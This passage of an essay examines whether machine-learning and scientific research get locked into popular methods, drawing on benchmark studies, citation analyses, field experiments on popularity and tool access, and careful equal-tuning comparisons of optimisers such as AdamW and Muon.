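| X | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 85 | 75 | 40 | 66.7 | **80** | 57.5 |
| Z | 50 | 65 | 85 | 66.7 | 57.5 | **75** |

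X wins the full benchmark without being best at anything. Y would have won if the designers had left out images, and Z if they had left out text. Averaging favours all-rounders, which may not be what a user with only one of these tasks needs.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in real results. SuperGLUE is a benchmark of eight language tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Ranking about 55 models on each of these selections produced six different winners and nearly 60 different rankings of the top three. On Long Range Arena, a test for transformers that handle long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks the paper examined separately.

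Most of the SuperGLUE models were transformers too, so choosing different tasks would often just have put a different transformer on top. SuperGLUE's predecessor, GLUE, is a better example of a benchmark that may have favoured a whole research direction. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits transformers because their attention can work across the texts. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. They think other, equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks for language. This is plausible, but a transformer could still have topped a benchmark without paired texts.

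A new method also competes with methods that researchers have long tuned to the benchmark. Researchers copy settings and code from earlier entries, and often start from an earlier model's trained parameters. A method that works differently can reuse less of this work. Correcting wrong labels in common benchmarks can also change the order of models with similar scores. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

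### Benchmarks and methods that researchers left

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and researchers have since abandoned or neglected some of the benchmarks popular then. ImageNet use peaked in 2022 in the papers sampled by *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). The share of papers about benchmarks rose from 10% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, based on partial data.

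Developers of leading language models have also stopped reporting scores on some well-known tests. Several models score above 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, so it no longer separates the best from the rest. The reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MMLU or for MATH-500, a mathematics test, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). This is what one would expect if researchers mainly wanted a useful common test. But the change made comparison harder for newcomers such as the developers of Indian models, which had their strongest results on these two tests and now have few scores to compare with those of the leaders. The assessment also warns that companies may leave out a score for strategic reasons.

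Methods can change quickly as well. *Citations Are Late* (2026) tracks 39,116 papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022. The share for recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47%. Researchers switched even though recurrent networks had a large community and years of tuning behind them.

That is evidence against strong lock-in to one type of neural network, and it fits the LSTM comparison, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale. But the switch was fairly easy, like the later move from sparse autoencoders to linear probes, because transformers could use the same text, GPUs and frameworks, and everyone could see how well they worked on existing benchmarks. The speed of this change is therefore weak evidence about whether the field could leave neural networks altogether.

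### Is computer science narrowing?

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked for concentration across 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The study calculated a Gini coefficient for each year from the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract. The coefficient stayed roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

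Researchers moved towards AI too. Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 occasions on which a researcher's main subject changed between AI, systems and theory, and 53.8% of these moves ended in AI. Many people also left AI, but their departures can make up at most 46.2% of the moves, because every move into AI starts in another subject. AI's net gain over the whole period was therefore at least about 70,000 moves.

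Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one could come. To measure this, they treat nouns in abstracts as ideas and count how many are in regular use. After AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and again after the transformer, the number grew towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it. The fall was steeper after the transformer. However, AI gained more new nouns and lost fewer than the rest of computer science did. AI could have been drawing attention away from other subjects, or it could have been the most productive place to work. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about whether enough other work survives for a successor to build on, which the record can't show until a successor arrives.

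Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, also find that computer science is narrowing. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025, measuring how much the terminology of two randomly chosen papers overlaps. In computer science, papers grew more alike almost steadily, mainly because so many were about deep learning and, later, generative AI. The trend began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021, whereas concentration in the keyword study kept rising.

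Papers can also grow more alike because of their format. Bekkerman and colleagues found a steep decline in topic diversity in the health and life sciences, but much of it came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. When they removed 105 stock phrases, the trend moved much closer to the flat ones in physics and mathematics. They did not remove such phrases from the computer science papers, although those had also become more uniform, with the share following one seven-section template rising from 1% to 19%.

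Large fields may be harder to change for another reason. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers from many fields. According to an immunologist's account in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, they found that when a field publishes more papers, new ones are less likely to become highly cited and established works become harder to challenge. One possible explanation is that nobody can read everything, so people cite what they expect their readers to know.

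However, citations can fail to reflect a change in researchers' methods. Disruption scores measure whether later papers cite a work instead of the older research it built on. *Citations Are Late* reports that these scores stayed close to zero while transformers replaced recurrent networks. BERT, one of the best-known early transformers, scored −0.06. A field's most-cited papers could therefore look entrenched while its methods were changing fast.

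### AI tools and the range of topics

Researchers in the natural sciences usually use AI as a tool rather than study it. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find papers that applied AI among 41.3 million published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, *Nature*, 2026).

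To compare the range of topics, they converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their central point and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI. The AI papers had a 4.63% shorter median distance and covered a smaller range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

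Each distance depends only on the farthest paper, so a few unusual papers could affect it. But a second measure, which depends on how evenly the papers are spread, also showed more concentration. Papers about neural networks also share a vocabulary, which might place them closer together even when they study different things.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than the same number of other papers. They conclude that AI narrows the range of topics in science as a whole, but their comparison does not establish this, because AI papers made up only 0.75% of the sample. Whether science has narrowed depends on what the people who used AI would otherwise have studied. Bekkerman and colleagues, who compared all papers in a discipline, found little sign of a general narrowing in physics up to 2025.

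AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, while funding, existing popularity and earlier impact had almost no relation to where scientists adopted AI. This is the pattern lock-in would produce if datasets attract research. Working in these areas may be sensible for each scientist, since AI performs best where there is data to learn from, but topics without data, such as some questions about the origins of natural phenomena, could fall further behind.

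Scientists also have a personal incentive to work on topics where data is plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Part of this gap could arise because productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, but an advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. They say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

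### Why biologists keep studying the same genes

Research on genes offers a better test of lock-in, because an experiment can point to a gene that hardly anyone has studied. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature after two decades of intensive work. That could be because those genes do little of interest, or because biologists chose genes that others were already studying.

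In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) could accurately predict how many papers there were about a gene and when the first appeared. They used a small set of the gene's chemical, physical and biological properties, along with what was known about related genes in laboratory animals. They could also predict how much money the US National Institutes of Health had spent on the gene.

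In a Pólya urn with equal colours, a colour's properties would not predict its final share, so that kind of luck cannot be the main explanation here. But a property may predict attention because it makes a gene important or because it made the gene easy to study with early laboratory methods. Stoeger and colleagues found promising genes that biologists still ignored, and discuss missing reagents, grant decisions and career risks as possible causes. A reagent, such as an antibody that detects one particular protein, makes a gene easier to study, much as a fast kernel makes a machine-learning method easier to test. If no suitable reagent exists, researchers have to make one first.

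*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* identifies where little-studied genes drop out of research. Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, so researchers don't have to choose which ones to study beforehand. Little-studied genes are often among the hits, the genes that respond in the experiment. Researchers then leave them out when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies don't return to them.

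This pattern is stronger evidence for lock-in over merit than anything in the machine-learning records, because the genes had new evidence in their favour and still got no attention. It is not conclusive, since a hit may be a false positive and a familiar gene is a safer choice because earlier work supports it. Authors also have good reason to discuss genes that readers will recognise and that other laboratories have the reagents to check. Each of these decisions is reasonable for the author, but together they keep the less familiar genes from becoming better known.

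The same habits persisted in the pandemic, even though a new disease changed which genes were worth studying. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* compared the early literature with genome-wide data on the human genes involved in infection, and found that researchers ignored the genes identified in the data unless biologists had already studied them heavily before 2020. The comparison came early, when follow-up work might already have been under way and nobody yet knew how important each gene was. In an emergency, it also made sense to start with genes for which drugs and reagents existed.

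Better publication data would not settle how much of this is lock-in, because talent and accumulated advantage can produce the same record. It would help to study an event that makes one gene or method more popular, or easier to work on, without making it better.

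## Experiments in which popularity or access to tools was changed

Some researchers have found or created events that changed popularity or access to tools. Suppose 100 of 200 new projects are chosen at random to get early support. The two halves are equally good on average, so if the supported half later does much better, the support is the likely cause. We can't assume the same equality in publication records, because the methods that attracted early support may have been better from the start.

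Researchers don't randomly assign access to a whole research tool, so economists look for accidents that made one tool cheaper but didn't affect similar ones. They then compare how much the use of each tool changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If papers that use the cheaper tool rise from 100 to 150 a year, while papers that use a similar tool rise from 100 to 120, economists attribute 30 of the 50 extra papers to the lower price. The method assumes that use of both tools would have grown equally fast without the price cut. Researchers can check whether the two followed similar trends before the cut, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

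### Eight histories for the same songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Most participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the same songs could gain popularity separately in eight similar audiences.

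The two experiments each had about 700 people per world. In the first, each person saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group.

Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where popularity was easier to see. But the participants had also changed. Salganik and colleagues report in their supplement that 36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though they doubt that this mattered much.

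The independent group's downloads measured the songs' quality, at least for this audience. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. People within one world largely agreed about which songs were popular, so anyone who saw only that world could have concluded that the hits deserved their success.

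The typical participant listened to one song, and the average was fewer than four of the 48. The download counts may therefore have worked mainly by influencing which songs people chose to listen to. Researchers, too, can try only a few of the methods they read about.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the ranking as a whole did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

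### Giving strangers an early success

Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues ran similar tests on working websites. They gave randomly chosen users an early success and then tracked what other people did (Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*).

| Website | Sample | Random boost | Later success without the boost | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | 200 new projects with no funding | A donation | 1.11 further donations on average | 2.49 |
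| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings after 14 days | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An award | Fewer awards after a month | More awards |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | Slightly fewer signatures | Slightly more |

The effect was large on Kickstarter, where 70% of projects that received a donation from the researchers also received money from someone else, compared with 39% of projects in the control group. The effect on petitions was too weak to distinguish from chance, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated that experiment with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of boosts. The more signatures the researchers added, the more other people signed, but *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* describes the effect as small.

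Bigger boosts did not produce proportionally bigger gains. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects given no help attracted at least one outside donor. This rose to 74% after one donation of 1% of the funding goal and to 87% after four such donations, but the difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. Part of the flattening comes from the measure, since the share of projects with an outside donor cannot exceed 100%. Still, University College London's press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), quotes team member Soong Moon Kang as saying that the initial boost is what matters and that it helps most where people start with very little.

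These experiments show less than Music Lab did about how far quality limits luck, because the researchers boosted only reviews they had judged very helpful and editors who were already among the most productive. A boost might do much less for poor work.

Grants provide evidence from a setting closer to science. Applicants who score just above a funding threshold are about as good as those just below it, so which of them get funded is close to random. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* cites a study of a European competition in which the narrow winners later won roughly twice as much grant money as the narrow losers. The ratio stayed fairly steady over time, as it did in van de Rijt's experiments. That fits proportional growth, under which an advantage from early luck lasts a long time but does not lead to a monopoly.

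### Cheaper access to engineered mice

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled two patented techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers delete a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco mice are prone to cancer. Academic laboratories needed expensive licences and had to report to DuPont each year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that reduced these requirements to a one-page form and a small fee.

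The agreements did not affect mice made in other ways, so Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in a draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, compared 212 Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,426 others. Most of the others were knock-out mice, in which researchers had disabled a gene using a technique whose patent nobody enforced. Scientists who use one of these mice normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of use.

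After the agreements, yearly citations to the articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice rose by 21% relative to the comparison group. The gain was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006. Cheaper access led mainly to research on new topics. Citations from papers with a keyword never before linked to that mouse rose by 25%, while citations from papers with only familiar keywords did not clearly change. Much of the increase came from senior scientists who had not cited the article before.

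The kind of research that grew depended on what had become easier. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and once they were easier to get, citations to them in basic-science journals rose by 78%. Scientists could already get Onco mice but risked legal trouble if they found a commercial use. Once that risk was gone, citations in applied journals rose by 56%. The Cre-lox figure is based on only 52 mice, so it is less certain than the overall result.

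The agreements were not random, since scientists had been asking for easier access for years, and citations to Onco mice had begun to rise slightly beforehand. Some scientists may also have switched from knock-out mice. This would barely distort the 21% estimate, because the comparison group was over ten times as large, but mouse research as a whole may have grown by less than the estimate suggests. The change in research direction matters more to the question of lock-in than the total. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues also found more newcomers and more varied research, with no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

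### A games sensor in the laboratory

Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console, on November 4, 2010. It cost $150, while earlier 3D cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000. Its built-in processing also replaced much of the code that researchers had written themselves. A week later, a Spanish student who did not own an Xbox released free software that connected the Kinect to ordinary computers. Microsoft had at first threatened to resist such changes, so researchers could hardly have planned for them.

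Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, followed authors in computer science and electrical engineering for four years before and after the launch. They matched each group to people with a similar earlier record of publications, co-authors and range of topics. The table shows average papers per year.

| Researchers | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
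|---|---|---|
| Already worked on motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Matched comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Started on motion sensing after the launch | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Matched comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 |

After adjustments, this is a gain of 9% for established researchers and 65% for newcomers. Newcomers also covered 65% more topics a year than their comparison group, while established researchers covered 8% more than theirs. For example, one newcomer who had studied sound waves began combining sound and video to detect seizures in babies.

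The estimate for newcomers is probably too high. To count as a newcomer, someone had to publish on motion sensing after 2010, and people who wrote many papers in those years were more likely to have one on any given subject. The group may include people who would have become more productive even without the Kinect. The 9% estimate for established researchers avoids this problem because they qualified through work done before the launch.

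Among authors new to the publication database, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014, which also suggests that the Kinect attracted people to the subject. There is no comparison group for this rise, so other causes may have contributed. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), Teodoridis found that the cheaper technology helped specialists from other areas enter the field, often through co-authors with broad knowledge.

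### AlphaFold and the choice of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of shapes predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, and by 2022 there were more than 200 million.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins. Experiments had already revealed the structures of 8% of them, so AlphaFold's predictions added little for this group. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 15–40% relative to this group, and papers on the other proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold. Early drug research showed no such shift in the first three years, although that estimate is imprecise.

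In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) counted new experimental structures for 530,495 proteins and compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 could predict with high confidence. When it could predict the whole protein with high confidence, new structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Structures with a new type of fold became less common.

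Both results can be true because they concern different activities. A biologist studying what a protein does can now start from a prediction instead of waiting for an experimental structure. For an experimenter, the same prediction makes a first structure less valuable but makes it easier to study how the protein changes shape or binds to a drug. Hill and Stein also found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed. That fits with the 41% rise if experimenters moved from poorly predicted proteins to well predicted ones.

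AlphaFold2's accuracy was not random either, since it predicts best for proteins with many evolutionary relatives and in areas where experimenters have already worked. Mohnen and Gans allow proteins with different histories to follow different trends, but they may have missed some relevant differences.

Experimental structures are also training data for later prediction systems. An unusual structure could help such a system with a whole family of proteins, but the laboratory that solves it receives little of that benefit. Mohnen and Gans therefore warn that AlphaFold2 could increase the amount of data but make it less varied. But AlphaFold2 also seems to have helped a wider range of people do well in the field. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that it benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities.

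### When a tool opens a neglected direction

Engineered mice and the Kinect widened research because they removed a barrier that had kept outsiders away. AlphaFold2 did the same for biologists who study what proteins do, but it drew experimenters towards proteins similar to those they already knew. A tool that works better for some problems than for others can open one direction while making another less attractive. The Kinect worked badly in bright sunlight, for instance, so it may have favoured research on indoor scenes, though Furman and Teodoridis did not test this. FlexAttention may have a similar effect in machine learning, because it makes variants of attention easy to try but does not help researchers try methods that replace attention.

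The Kickstarter results suggest that a little help has the largest effect on projects that have none. If research works the same way, a first usable kernel for a neglected method would attract more new work than another improvement to a popular one. However, a Kickstarter donor only has to decide whether a project looks promising, while a researcher also needs the method to work. The rising-bandit examples show that a method that improves slowly at first may need support for a long time before it works.

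### From songs and mice to machine learning

The Music Lab experiment measured the effect of popularity alone, because a song does not improve when people download it. A machine-learning method that takes an early lead also improves as people tune it and build software for it, so luck could have a larger effect on methods than it had on songs.

Researchers, however, have more evidence about quality than the teenagers had, and more reason to study it. A method that scores badly on every benchmark is unlikely to become popular just because others use it. But benchmark scores also depend on past investment, so they do much less to keep researchers from favoring a leading method that a neglected rival could overtake after several years of work.

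The mouse result applies most directly where a company restricts access to a tool, as DuPont did with its mice and as companies do with the parameters of their private models. Most machine-learning frameworks are already free, so a cheaper licence would change little. The Kinect is a closer parallel to the GPU than the mice are, since both were made for video games and then adopted by computer scientists. The Kinect is also the only one of these tools whose effects were measured mainly among computer scientists and engineers. But it made a particular task easier, while GPUs speed up some methods far more than others across many tasks.

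Researchers could run a more direct test by listing 200 little-used operations and publishing fast kernels for a random half. The kernels could be inexpensive, since an AI agent can now write some for a few dollars. If those operations then appeared in more papers than the other half, the kernels would be the cause. A funder could run a similar test with GPU time by holding a lottery among proposals that reviewers had rated equally.

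Such a test would measure how strongly tools attract research, but a rise in papers would not prove that the neglected methods were good. The mouse, Kinect and AlphaFold studies have the same limitation, because they count papers, citations and structures. To find out whether researchers had moved to a better method, someone would have to compare it with its rivals, giving each the same tuning, computing time and engineering.

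## Comparing methods after equal effort

Researchers rarely compare methods after equal effort. Published results are a poor substitute because they reflect both a method's quality and the work people have put into it. Early success attracts much of that work, so anyone who learns from the results, including an AI judge trained on research outcomes, may attribute the effects of the work to the method's quality.

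One remedy is to compare only methods that have received the same investment. This helps if one method received more because of luck or a good fit with existing chips. Investment is then a confounder, a factor that is associated with one method and also raises its score. But researchers also invest in a method because it is good. If they kept tuning it because it improved more than they expected, those improvements partly reflect the method's strength, and subtracting them all would make it look worse than it is.

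Looking only at methods with equal investment can also create false patterns. Suppose half of all new ideas are good and half suit GPUs, with no connection between the two, and researchers invest in any idea that is good or suits GPUs. Among the ideas they invest in, all of those that don't suit GPUs are good, but only half of those that suit GPUs are good. Someone who studied only these ideas would conclude that suiting GPUs makes an idea worse. Statisticians call this collider bias. An experimenter can avoid it by deciding how much work each method gets, so that the amount doesn't depend on how promising the method looked or which chips it suited.

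Unpublished failures add to the problem. Two equally good methods might have scores that vary by luck, following the same bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If 100 groups try one method and five try the other, the best of the 100 results will on average be about 1.3 points higher than the best of the five. Readers who had the other 103 results could see that the gap came from luck and the number of attempts, but few people publish a score that falls short of the best.

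### How tuning can change the winner

The effect of unequal tuning is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say that a method's score is its initial quality plus 2 points for each doubling of one plus the number of tuning trials:

score = quality + 2 × log₂(1 + trials)

Method A has a quality of 70 and has had 63 trials, which count as six doublings. Each doubling adds two points, so A scores 82. Method B has a quality of 74 but has had only 3 trials, which count as two doublings, so it scores 78. A leads in the published results, but with 63 trials each, B would win by 86 to 82.

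This correction assumes that tuning helps both methods equally. B might instead have a quality of 76 and gain only 1 point per doubling. It would still score 78 after 3 trials, so the published results would be the same.

| Trials for each method | A | B, if it gains 2 points per doubling | B, if it gains 1 point per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 74 | 76 |
| 3 | 74 | 78 | 78 |
| 63 | 82 | 86 | 82 |
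| 1,023 | 90 | 94 | 86 |

If B gains only 1 point per doubling, it wins when each method gets fewer than 63 trials, and A wins when each gets more. As with rising bandits, the only way to find out how much B improves is to keep working on it.

### Re-testing optimisers

Some of the most careful equal-effort comparisons concern optimisers, the rules that decide how to change a network's parameters at each training step. Researchers can swap one optimiser for another while keeping the same model, data and chip. The usual choice is AdamW, which updates each parameter w separately:

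w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the gradient, which measures how the error changes with the parameter w, and v is a running average of the gradient's square. The learning rate is η, the weight decay λ pulls w towards zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Newer optimisers such as Muon and Soap update a whole matrix of parameters together, so they can use relationships between parameters that AdamW ignores.

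Papers on new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers had compared their method with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had copied its settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned version of it.

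Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the first phase, they varied one setting at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, by more than 0.003, repeating the process until no change helped. In one example, they lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 by using a longer warm-up (the start of training, when the learning rate gradually rises) and a smaller batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update).

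The first phase covered six combinations of model size and amount of text. For six more combinations, the researchers re-tuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. AdamW had four of these, while Muon had only the learning rate. In the third phase, they used all twelve combinations to fit a formula for each setting:

best value = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula gave them settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, which needed too much compute to tune fully for every optimiser. They ran one full search at this size, for AdamW, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

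Wen and colleagues measured an optimiser's speed by estimating how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest ones updated whole matrices, but their speed fell to about 1.1 times AdamW's at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored higher on ten language tests, averaging 66.98% compared with AdamW's 67.15%.

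Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion, another optimiser in the study, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much a method's apparent advantage can shrink when the baseline is tuned too. The study tested a version of Muon that reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls. In tiny models, with under 2 million active parameters, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much computation to match this version when both used the same settings, but only 1.03 times as much after Xin tuned both. The share of the advantage that remained after tuning rose from about 10% to 21% in models eight times larger. This remaining advantage may matter more in larger models, although Xin trained only one model per setting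 at the larger sizes.

### Why careful studies disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tuned with similar care but got a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, which both build on AdamW, performed best, ahead of Muon and Soap. Wen and colleagues had found Muon clearly better than MARS and had not tested AdEMAMix.

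Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, which depends partly on hardware. They trained on 128 TPU chips, which need batches of at least 400,000 tokens to run efficiently. Semenov and colleagues appear to have used between one and eight GPUs, and tuned most extensively with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce this noise by combining gradients from many steps. If this explanation is right, the number of chips a laboratory owns can affect which optimiser it finds best.

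The explanation does not fit MARS very well, however. In Semenov and colleagues' own tests, MARS did badly with the smallest batches but came second with batches of about a million tokens. Learning rates may account for more of the disagreement. For their larger models, Wen and colleagues found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, which they chose partly by tuning smaller models.

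Default settings in shared software can also change which method performs best, so researchers who download the software may get a result that depends on its defaults. In earlier work that used settings common in popular training programs, Soap had looked better than AdamW. Semenov and colleagues compared the two on a model with 583 million parameters and found that AdamW won after they changed the weight decay, the final learning rate and an extra term in the loss.

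It is also unclear whether the advantage of matrix-based optimisers fades as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to model size. With these rules, Muon, Soap and the related optimiser Shampoo stayed nearly 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage soon disappeared when they used the wrong rules.

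Some of the researchers behind the 1.1 figure have since improved on it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix constant. With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% before. But Hyperball can help AdamW's family too. In a public speed test, it cut the steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875, while Muon needed 3,325 with or without it. Comparing Muon with Hyperball to AdamW without it therefore credits Muon with an improvement that AdamW could also use.

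### Equal data or equal time

Most of these speedups are measured in text or training steps, not hours. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW both ways. The study tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser on each of four small tasks, two with text and two with images. With equal data, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 pairs of final runs. With equal time on one A100 GPU, Muon kept an advantage of about 20% on images, but AdamW was 3–7% better on text.

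Muon lost on text because its updates were slow. They took 56–70% of the training time across the four tasks, compared with 6–9% for AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues used Muon's standard published code and small batches, which make updates a larger share of training time. Faster code could reverse the result without changing Muon's mathematics.

In larger models, too, a method's advantage per step can shrink when measured by running time. According to *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon kept its advantage per step in models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but its extra computation and communication between chips offset some or all of that advantage. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon and Soap reached an 18% lower loss than AdamW after the same number of passes through the data. After the same running time, their loss was still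 lower, but by a much smaller margin.

AdamW is easy to divide among many chips because it treats each parameter separately. Muon and Soap need whole matrices, which standard training software cuts into pieces. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Nvidia solved this with new software that gives each GPU complete layers. They trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them active at a time, and both Muon and Soap beat AdamW. Both also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse.

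This result counts against a prediction by Wen and colleagues, who had extrapolated from smaller models that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But it is not a pure test of the optimisers, because very large batches favour Muon and Soap, and the Nvidia team chose learning rates by matching the typical size of each optimiser's updates, which may not give each one its best rate.

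Xu (2026) argues in *Survey of Optimizers* that AdamW owes its position partly to reliable software and years of tested recipes, so a rival has to offer more than a lower loss. Some developers have now decided that Muon offers enough. Xin reports that Microsoft used it to train MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The field's attachment to AdamW did not prevent them from switching, perhaps because Muon can train the same models on the same chips.

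### AlgoPerf: a contest with fixed rules

A contest can settle many of these choices before anyone knows the results. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round of AlgoPerf, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Each entry had to train networks for eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, on identical machines with eight GPUs. The organisers measured how long each entry took to reach a target score on each task.

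The contest had two divisions. In the first, entrants gave a range for each setting, and the organisers tried five combinations and kept the fastest result. They repeated this five times and took the median. In the second, entries had to work without outside tuning, and any time they spent tuning themselves counted as training time.

Shampoo won the division with tuning. It was on average 28% faster than the baseline, a close relative of AdamW, though it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks. The speedup was in wall-clock time, so a matrix-based optimiser can train faster than AdamW's family if its code is good enough. Schedule-Free AdamW won the other division and was about 8% faster than that division's baseline.

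Fair tests on this scale are expensive. Scoring the entries took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or nearly 400,000 GPU hours, and few neglected methods have a sponsor who would pay for that much computing.

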